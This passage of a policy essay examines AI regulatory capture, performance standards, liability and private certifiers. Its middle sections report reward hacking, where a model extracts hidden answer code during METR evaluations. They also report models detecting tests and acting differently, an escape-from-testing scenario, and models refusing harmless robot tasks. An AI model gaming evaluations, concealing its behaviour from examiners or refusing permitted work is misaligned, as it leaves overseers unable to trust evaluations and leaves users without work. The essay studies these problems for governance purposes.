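Delay can weaken a law without changing its duties. Birhane and colleagues accuse the European Commission of uncritically adopting industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. The law simplifying the Act entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

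The same study tries to map capture more widely. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Apart from efforts to influence public debate and research, the most common category was evading the law, which includes disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws. But a company that breaks privacy law hasn't necessarily influenced policy, so many of the 249 instances would fall outside Wei's definition of capture.

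The numbers also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles drawn from their own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The two people labelling each article at first chose identical labels for 21 of the 100 and had no label in common for 35, though they later settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

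### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also use safety research to hold off regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and technology that helps it change what future law will require.

One of their examples of avoidance is synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records. A company that trains a model on synthetic medical records may be able to argue that privacy law doesn't apply, because the records describe no real patient.

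Their main example of changing the law is AI model testing. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, and they base voluntary safety frameworks on the results. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI used that word in 2023, and in 2024 Dario Amodei told California that the newness of the field was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then strengthens the case for relying on the voluntary frameworks while the science matures.

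A new test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to decide whether the company is taken to court. Yew and Judge argue that judging a technique by its stated purpose leaves out its effect on regulation. They don't argue that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

If a company accepts binding rules once the tests improve, its earlier opposition was more likely caution than delay. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, which is evidence that its 2024 letter was not a plan to put off regulation forever. But by then the company had spent two more years under mostly voluntary rules.

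### What a broad mandate lets an agency leave undone

An agency with a broad mandate can weaken a safety law without changing a word of it. Suppose obeying a rule costs a developer c, the fine for breaking it is F, and the chance that the agency catches and fines an offender is p. A developer that cares only about money obeys if

p × F ≥ c

If compliance costs $50 million and the fine is $200 million, the developer obeys as long as the agency pursues at least 25 per cent of violations. If the agency pursues 40 per cent, the expected fine is $80 million. If it pursues only 10 per cent, the expected fine falls to $20 million, and breaking the rule is cheaper than following it.

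American law makes this kind of weakening hard to challenge. A developer can challenge a fine in court, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. An official who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has a reason to enforce too little, even if no company has tried to influence her.

The agency could also accept a developer's own safety framework as proof of compliance. That saves work, and the developer probably knows its models best. But the developer can then change its legal duty by editing its document. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If a regulator had treated the earlier framework as the standard and agreed in advance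 to accept updates, that change would have removed a binding duty without a vote or a public hearing.

Officials can also weaken a rule by reading its undefined terms narrowly. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment, reaches the internet and is shut down an hour later, having done no damage. If the regulator accepts the developer's view that an incident must involve harm, it will never receive a report of the escape and will have one less reason to examine the model more closely. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, because Boeing controlled much of what the agency knew about the plane.

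Weak rules may also be easier to win than entry barriers. In the hypothetical case of the three developers, the laggard would fight the leader's three-month test. If the leader asked the regulator to accept a signed statement instead, the laggard and the open-weight company would probably agree. Opposition would have to come from the public or from safety groups, which usually have less money than the developers and less access to the regulator's technical staff.

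### Strict rules for others

A company can ask for strict rules in one place and weak ones in another. Several of Wei's experts said that companies were pressing governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the general-purpose models behind them. Under such a law, a hospital that buys a model has to prove that its diagnostic tool is safe, while the developer that sold the model may have no duties. A former congressional staffer described another tactic, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that only its competitors have to change.

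Moving the duties to customers can make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than no standard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer does 6 units of safety work and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 8. If the developer did less, the specialist wouldn't make up the difference and the product wouldn't sell. Then a law requires the specialist's product to have at least 7 units. The developer can now cut its own work to 3, because the specialist must add 4 to comply. Safety falls from 8 to 7, the specialist's work doubles and the developer's halves. In the model, suitable standards for both firms avoid this problem and can improve performance as well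 as safety. The result is theoretical, and a hospital with several developers to choose from could refuse to buy from a less careful one.

### Is overregulation the bigger danger?

Some scholars worry less about weak rules than about laws that benefit large companies. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that new technologies, from the printing press to video games, go through a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. It also argues that large technology companies are the most likely to benefit from laws meant to restrain them, because they are the best organised, and that leaving AI to general law would prevent this.

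The article recommends little or no AI-specific regulation, which is roughly what many of Wei's experts feared, so its disagreement with them is sharper than it looks. A lack of new law can be capture only if the public needed that law. Anyone who thinks existing fraud, contract and injury law can deal with AI will see industry's resistance to new statutes as self-interested but harmless.

Whether strict rules are worth having depends largely on how likely a disaster is. Suppose they cost the public $12 billion a year in delayed products and weaker competition, and would halve the yearly chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. If that chance is 4 per cent, the rules prevent $20 billion of expected harm a year, which is more than they cost, but if it is 1 per cent, they prevent only $5 billion. Experts' estimates of the chance differ by far more than a factor of four. Court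 claims after the accident might be worth little if the developer couldn't pay.

Critics of regulation also worry that a regulator won't stay small. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that an agency created only to prevent catastrophes, as the sponsors of S.B. 1047 intended, would gradually start regulating how people use AI because of political pressure and its staff's own incentives. The agency could easily do this while continuing to neglect its original task, since limiting chatbots in schools is more visible than checking a developer's test for dangerous abilities. People who fear weak rules and people who fear overregulation could then both be right about the agency.

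The argument about China, which is more common in politics, is that safety rules would slow American developers and let Chinese ones take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI poses real problems for national security but argues that they call for stronger regulation, and that fear of a rival has led governments on both sides to give up safeguards. The argument about China is much stronger against some rules than others. A developer could lose its lead if it had to wait a year before release, but having to report accidents would hardly slow it down. According to Wei's experts, companies have used the argument to oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI.

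## How does an outcome-focused mandate change what firms can gain?

In the hypothetical case of the three developers, the leader earns $1.2 billion because the rule makes its rival wait three months, no matter how safe the rival's model is. An outcome-focused mandate would set a limit on danger and let developers release any model that stayed below it. The rival would wait only as long as the measurement took. The leader would then have a reason to lobby over the measurement, and its gain from doing so would depend on how well anyone can measure the danger.

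### One aim, three rules

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, target what the firm does. Management-based rules target its planning. An outcome-focused mandate relies on performance-based rules, which target results such as pollution or injuries. The table applies all three types to the aim of stopping a model from giving serious help with a biological weapon.

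| Type of rule | Stage | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Acting | Remove a listed set of virology papers from the training data and run an approved filter on every answer |
| Management-based | Planning | Write and follow a plan for finding and reducing the risk, and keep records for inspectors |
| Performance-based | Results | Show that the model gives working help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by experts in a published test |

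The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rule for meat and poultry plants is management-based. It requires plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set their own limit for each point and keep records.

Much current AI safety law, including S.B. 53, is also management-based and leaves most of the judgment to developers. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI rated three new models "High" for biological and chemical risk on its own scale, chose the safeguards, and judged that they would "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

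A performance-based rule can still be vague, like an order to release only safe models. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives an example from railways. A rule can vaguely require a railway to keep the plants beside its track from becoming a fire hazard, or specifically require it to keep them at least three feet away.

### What firms could no longer win

A leader that spends $80 million a year on an answer filter could profit from a prescriptive rule that made everyone use one. But a laggard might get equally good results by spending $30 million to remove dangerous papers from its training data. Under a performance-based rule, that laggard already complies, so the leader gains nothing by praising its filter to officials. It could save $50 million by copying the laggard.

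An outcome-focused mandate also makes it harder for firms to delay their rivals. If the laggard's model passes after a week of testing, it goes on sale then, and the leader's gain from the delay falls from $1.2 billion to about $92 million. The laggard couldn't get the leader's next model paused unless that model exceeded the limit.

Small firms could still be at a disadvantage. Coglianese and colleagues, who summarise a workshop of regulators and researchers, report that some firms would rather be told what to do than pay to work out how to reach a result. Governments and trade associations sometimes publish codes of practice to help such firms, but these codes can turn into the prescriptive rules that the performance standard was supposed to replace. A leading firm that helped write the code might then have its own methods made mandatory.

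A rule can also require a result that only one method can reach. In the early 1970s, new American coal-fired power stations had to keep sulphur dioxide below a fixed amount per unit of heat, which they could do by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. In 1977 Congress changed the law so that new stations had to remove a percentage of the sulphur whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing scrubbers to clean the exhaust gas. This removed much of western coal's advantage. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and environmental groups had formed an alliance to get the 1977 requirement.

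The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, says well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules about design. That is plausible, but when Coglianese and colleagues looked in the early 2000s for systematic studies comparing the two, they found none.

### Where the lobbying would go

A performance-based rule needs somebody to make at least five choices, and each of them favours some firms over others.

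| Choice | One option, and who gains | Another option, and who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome counts | Only help with weapons of mass death: AI developers | Faulty legal and medical advice as well: lawyers and doctors |
| Where to set the limit | What only the leader can reach: the leader | What most developers can reach: laggards |
| Which test to use | The model as released: open-weight developers | The model after experts try to strip out its safeguards: developers that keep their weights private |
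| Who has to prove the case | The developer: firms with products already on sale | The regulator: firms with a new model waiting |
| Who measures | The developer: firms with a lot to hide | An outside evaluator: evaluators, and firms that already work with them |

The limit also determines how long the test takes. If a model gives no dangerous help in n attempts, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly

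3/n

They therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If a team of experts can make 300 attempts a day, the first test takes 10 working days and the second takes 100, or nearly five months. The leader could win back more than its three-month delay by asking for a stricter limit, while appearing to act in the public interest.

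With a shorter test, the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 1,000, so neither side can prove whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

A strict limit could also drive a developer out of the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing firms. Minimum safety levels make the developer and its customers invest more in safety, and Tsoy doesn't find that weak standards backfire, as an earlier model had predicted they would. But strict levels cut profits and might make the developer leave. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes, and it has only one developer. With two, the stronger one might accept lower profits for a while if the limit drove out its rival.

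Firms would have as much reason to fight over the test, because a model's results can depend on how it is tested. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as putting a Salmonella culture in a fridge meant for reagents. In the simplest version, the model wrote in a chat what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it controlled a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, chose the dangerous action in 2 per cent of the chats and 80 per cent of the robot simulations. OpenAI's two models stayed at or below 10 per cent in every version.

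DeepSeek would therefore prefer a chat test, on which its model did as well as OpenAI's, while OpenAI would prefer the robot test. But if the test also counted harmless tasks that a model refused or left unfinished, OpenAI would do worst. Its models left 20 and 28 per cent of these undone when they controlled a robot, against 9 to 12 per cent for the other four models. Alt, who works for a robotics company, cautions that the results for individual models are only hypotheses because there were so few tasks. Still, a regulator that had to adopt one of these tests would favour some firms over others, even if none had lobbied it.

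### Disasters too rare to count

A legislature that fears catastrophes would ideally limit them directly. Coglianese and colleagues point out that this is difficult because inspectors have to predict whether a nuclear reactor will melt down, whereas they can continuously measure what comes out of a smokestack.

Suppose five developers work for five years without causing a catastrophe, which gives 25 developer-years. Let p be each developer's chance of causing one in a given year, and assume that it is the same for all five and never changes. The highest value of p that is still consistent with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, solves

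(1 − p)^25 = 0.05

which gives about 11 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 12 per cent.) If p really were that high, the chance of at least one catastrophe somewhere in the industry would be about 45 per cent a year. Five clean years are therefore compatible with an extremely dangerous industry. It would take about 300 clean developer-years, or 60 years for five developers, to show that p is below 1 per cent, and the models that produced most of that record would be long obsolete.

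The regulator therefore has to limit a proxy, something it can measure and believes is related to the danger, such as the rate of dangerous answers in a test. But nobody has seen enough AI disasters to know how closely any proxy tracks the risk. Halving the rate of dangerous answers might halve the risk, or barely change it if a determined terrorist can keep asking until one attempt works. Firms can argue for the proxy that suits them, and there is little evidence to contradict them.

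Firms may also believe their own arguments. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm reads its own predictions too favourably. Other participants noted that the more complicated the predictions are, the fewer outsiders can check them, so officials rely on consultants or on the firms.

Common kinds of misbehaviour are easier to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave by giving it the beginnings of real conversations and having it write the next reply. Overall, their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming it would behave like its predecessor, though they were usually better where behaviour changed substantially.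 One form of cheating was 21 times as common as they had predicted.

Once the model was on sale, however, OpenAI could measure these rates directly. A law that capped misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations would be a real performance standard, at least for behaviour this common. But OpenAI holds the records, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, writes that governments know little about how these systems behave beyond what companies have chosen to disclose. Outsiders could do a rough check, since Williams and colleagues found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful predictions.

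### One model, three scores

A legislature might also use a model's general ability as a proxy, on the reasoning that a model able to work alone for weeks could do more damage than one limited to a few minutes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

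When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's score depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
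| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. But suppose a law required government approval for every model with a time horizon above 40 hours. OpenAI could say that a model that cheats hasn't done the task, so its score is 11.3 hours and it needs no approval. A competitor could reply that finding a hidden answer is the kind of ability the law should cover, so the score is over 270 hours. Both positions are reasonable. METR's standard method sensibly avoids crediting a model with work it didn't do. If a statute used that method, however, a model would be less likely to need approval the more it cheated.

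The law would also have to specify who controls publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Behaving well for the examiner

A model can also get a good score by behaving differently during a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76 per cent of the time and the best would do so 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company was its best at telling the two apart.

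This matters only if models act on what they recognise, and the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 37 open-weight models, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was presented as hypothetical. In Alt's experiments, DeepSeek's model acted dangerously in 24 per cent of the cases where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. But it once mixed bleach with acid even after guessing that it was in a test, reasoning that "the eval probably wants the pour done". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

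Some evaluators already discount good scores from models that recognise tests. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because it so often recognised the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Under a law that set a numerical limit on misbehaviour, the same low rates could count as a pass.

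In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen could sell cars that appeared to comply without paying for actual compliance, which gave it an advantage over any competitor that did comply. An AI developer could gain a similar advantage unintentionally if it trained its models on situations that looked like the regulator's test.

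Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The EU later added road tests to its laboratory tests, and carmakers lobbied for leeway. The limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but EU governments agreed that new models could at first emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test and still pass.

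### Smokestacks and leaking walls

Coal-fired power stations eventually got a performance standard that worked. In 1990 Congress voted to cap their total sulphur dioxide emissions and require a permit for each ton emitted. A station could install a scrubber, switch to cleaner coal or buy permits from another station, but it had to measure its emissions continuously. The industry's emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though it generated about a quarter more electricity from coal. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because cheaper rail freight was making low-sulphur western coal affordable farther east.

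Companies still lobbied, mainly over permits. Congress gave most of the permits away and granted extra ones to power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. But the law fixed the eventual national total of permits, so in the long run these favours moved money between companies without allowing more pollution.

New Zealand tried a performance standard for a result that takes years to appear. Its building code, in force from 1992, required outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage and structural parts to last at least 50 years, but let builders choose how to achieve this. Councils and private certifiers had to approve buildings before anyone could see how long they would last, so they relied on predictions. Builders put up many houses with new kinds of cladding, narrow eaves or none, and untreated timber frames that rotted when water got in. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated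 that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

The performance standard was only one cause. The building regulator had also made a mistake in a prescriptive document, which accepted untreated timber as a way to comply. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the episode in 2003, put much of the blame on weak accountability. By the time the walls leaked, many of the companies that had built the houses no longer existed, so owners and local councils paid much of the cost.

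### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is a performance-based rule that doesn't require developers to pass a test. A developer chooses its own safety measures and pays for the damage if they fail. In a 2024 article, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for harm from advanced AI, under which the developer would pay even if it had been careful. A firm would then have little to gain from persuading officials to endorse its safety measures, because courts would look only at the damage. Under the more common rule of negligence, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, so leading firms could benefit from having their own practices accepted as the standard.

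The main difficulty is that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Let q be the chance of a disaster, D the damage and A the developer's assets. The most it can expect to pay is

q × min(D, A)

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets expects to pay only $20 million, and one with $500 million expects to pay only $500,000. Neither has enough reason to be careful, and the smaller one can save more by skimping on safety. A large company might also put its riskiest work into a small subsidiary.

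Weil proposes higher damages for smaller accidents that reveal the danger. If one in ten such releases causes a minor accident, a court could add $9.8 billion to the damages each time. The large developer's expected payment would then rise by $980 million, to the full $1 billion. The small developer still couldn't pay, so Weil would also require insurance. The premium could keep small firms out of the market, though a firm that can't afford to insure its risks may be too dangerous to allow.

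Courts and insurers would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so developers would hire experts to argue about the same proxies. Developers could also ask legislators to cap damages, or to protect any developer that follows an approved standard from lawsuits. That protection would again make it valuable for a firm to get its own methods approved.

### When would there be less to win?

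A performance standard reduces rent-seeking most when reasonable measurement methods give nearly the same answer. If every defensible method had given GPT-5.6 Sol a score between 11 and 12 hours, lobbying over the method could have changed the result only if the legal limit fell in that range. The actual scores ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, so such lobbying could change the result under almost any limit.

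An agreed method of measurement isn't enough if the firm can tell when inspectors are measuring, as Volkswagen could, or if it may close before the result appears, as many New Zealand builders did. Someone outside the firm must also be able to check the figures. Sulphur dioxide emissions met these conditions unusually well. In AI, common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations comes closest to meeting them, provided that outsiders can inspect the records. Help with biological weapons is harder to measure, because evaluators can count dangerous answers but can't say how many deaths a given count implies.

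Coglianese and Lazer would use performance-based rules where results are easy to measure, and prescriptive rules where firms are alike and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds. Frontier AI changes quickly and its worst dangers are the hardest to measure, so by their reasoning a legislature should set limits on the risks evaluators can measure and require firms to write plans for managing the rest. Officials would then have to judge what a good plan looks like. The leading firm might stop lobbying over the limits and instead try to get its own plan adopted as the template for other firms.

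## Do private regulators and outside evaluators resist capture better?

Developers have reason to win over the officials who judge whether their safety plans are good enough. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a "regulatory market" in which private regulators would compete for customers and take over much of this work.

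Government would set the outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives working help with a nerve agent. It would license several private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would choose their own methods. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) suggest that private regulators could also have the power to fine developers, demand audits and revoke licences. A developer could switch if another regulator did the job more cheaply, and government would withdraw the licence of a private regulator that failed.

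This would remove much of what a leading developer can gain from a prescriptive rule. Suppose the leader in the invented three-developer case persuades its own regulator to require a three-month test. The test delays only the leader's models, because the laggard can hire a regulator that secures the same outcome with a week of testing. To delay the laggard too, the leader would have to persuade every private regulator, or get the government to refuse licences to those with shorter tests.

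The risk of weak rules may grow, though. Bova and colleagues think that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators it might work with. But a developer needs only one that will go easy on it. If each of n regulators independently has a chance a of being lenient, the chance that at least one is lenient is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a single agency has a 20 per cent chance of being lenient, and each of five private regulators independently has the same chance, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five is lenient. A lenient agency goes easy on the whole industry, but a lenient private regulator goes easy only on its own clients, so the damage it does depends on how many developers move to it.

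### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adapts the idea so that no developer has to take part. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards, certify the developers that met them and audit each one every year. In return, victims couldn't sue a certified developer for harm that somebody else caused by misusing its model. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It wouldn't cover claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing.

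Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to the economy. He expects that without liability protection, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first standards for AI developers. But that protection would give each firm a reason to press the private bodies to adopt its own methods as the standard. Ball would accept a compromise that limits full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage.

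Ball wants the commission to judge applicants on their technical ability and would deny it any broad power to write rules, so groups such as a lawyers' association would gain little by lobbying it. He worries more about the private bodies, because they would need to recruit from the companies they certify. He suggests making their staff sell shares in AI developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

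Ball's proposal is also meant to discourage developers from seeking out the most lenient certifier. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier that accepts risky clients.

Whether this works depends on the numbers. Let s be what a developer saves each year by using a lenient certifier, V the value of a year's protection, T the number of years it would go without protection after a revocation, and p the chance of a revocation in a given year. The lenient certifier is the cheaper choice when

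s > p × T × V

Suppose the lenient certifier saves the developer $25 million a year and the protection is worth $100 million a year. If revocation would leave the developer unprotected for a year while it finds a new certifier, it will choose the lenient one unless the yearly chance of revocation is above 25 per cent. If it would be unprotected for four years, that threshold falls to just over 6 per cent.

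A commission might also hesitate to close a certifier that most of the industry used. Accounting offers a precedent. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after its audits of the energy company Enron, left four large accounting firms. Three years later, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer its prosecution. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another large auditor.

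### What California enacted

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the California bill. The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker than Ball's proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of each version of the bill, which was originally about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records.

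Legislators replaced that text with a plan close to Ball's. The state attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer could defend itself against an injury claim by showing that its model was certified when the injury occurred. An amendment reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. Later amendments removed the presumption. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an intermediate draft with a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", neither of which is in the final law.

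California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the enacted text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

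If somebody sues a developer, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That gives the developer some reason to prefer a strict evaluator, because the plaintiff's lawyers can tell the jury if the audit was lenient. But the developer also has less reason to hire an evaluator at all, because an audit doesn't guarantee protection. Ball's proposal has the opposite weakness, since a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth a lot to a developer even if it comes from a lenient certifier.

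A developer that wants an assessment chooses the evaluator and may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year. The agency also has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving suggestions, but they could also agree on criteria that suit them all and burden a small open-weight developer that has no engineer in the groups.

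Newsom signed a companion law the same day. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 auditors must join a public register before selling an audit of whether an AI system's controls meet state law. They may not check their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

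An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. A developer could still reward a lenient auditor with a job as soon as the audit ends. The law is stricter about movement in the other direction. For 12 months, auditing firms can't assign a developer's former employees to audit matters for which they had important responsibilities.

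The auditor gives its report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. A developer that dislikes the result could therefore keep it private, unless another law required disclosure.

### The credit-rating agencies

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely investors are to be repaid. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, officially recognised certain agencies. Many financial rules then made it easier for banks and funds to hold bonds that those agencies graded highly. A top grade was therefore valuable to a bond's issuer even if it was wrong, much as a certificate would be under Ball's plan.

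The issuer also chose and paid the agency. A bank packaging mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offered the best grade. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given that grade that year.

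Competition may have made credit ratings less accurate. In 2011 the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher corporate bond ratings in the industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, took the most business from them. The two agencies' ratings in those industries also became poorer predictors of default. This is some evidence against regulatory markets, which rely on competition to improve the regulators.

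The bad mortgage ratings resulted from error as well as lenience. The agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and many investors who paid for their own research made the same mistake. Government also lacked the power that Hadfield and Clark would give it. Congress put the agencies under formal SEC supervision in 2006 but forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of their ratings, so the SEC couldn't easily punish an agency for being wrong. An AI regulator with that power would still have to notice errors in time, without waiting for a catastrophe to show which evaluators were too generous.

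### Random auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem with pollution audits. Factories had to submit an audit every year, but they hired and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

Researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon afterwards, other teams repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors.

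Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

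The factories under the new rules also reduced their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is the best evidence that changing who selects and pays an evaluator can make reports more accurate and reduce pollution. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental auditors.

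The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied the central pool but not the repeat measurements might get a much smaller improvement.

AI evaluations would also be harder to check. An inspector who returns to a chimney can measure the same gas with the same equipment, but two honest evaluators can get very different results from one AI model, as METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A discrepancy would therefore be weak evidence that the original evaluator had been lenient. Assigning evaluators at random would also offer less protection when few are qualified. If only three organisations can run an advanced biological test, a developer could cultivate all of them.

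### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Bova and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay the private regulators in a regulatory market. In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe conduct. Developers see this choice and then decide how careful to be.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails in the model. Suppose good tools cost a regulator $1 million per client and the government pays a bounty of $1.2 million. The table uses the model's main assumptions, including that a regulator without good tools catches nobody.

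| How the government pays | Profit with good tools, which make developers behave | Profit without them, when developers cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching an unsafe developer | −$1 million | $0 |
| Always, unless the regulator misses an unsafe developer | $0.2 million | $0 |

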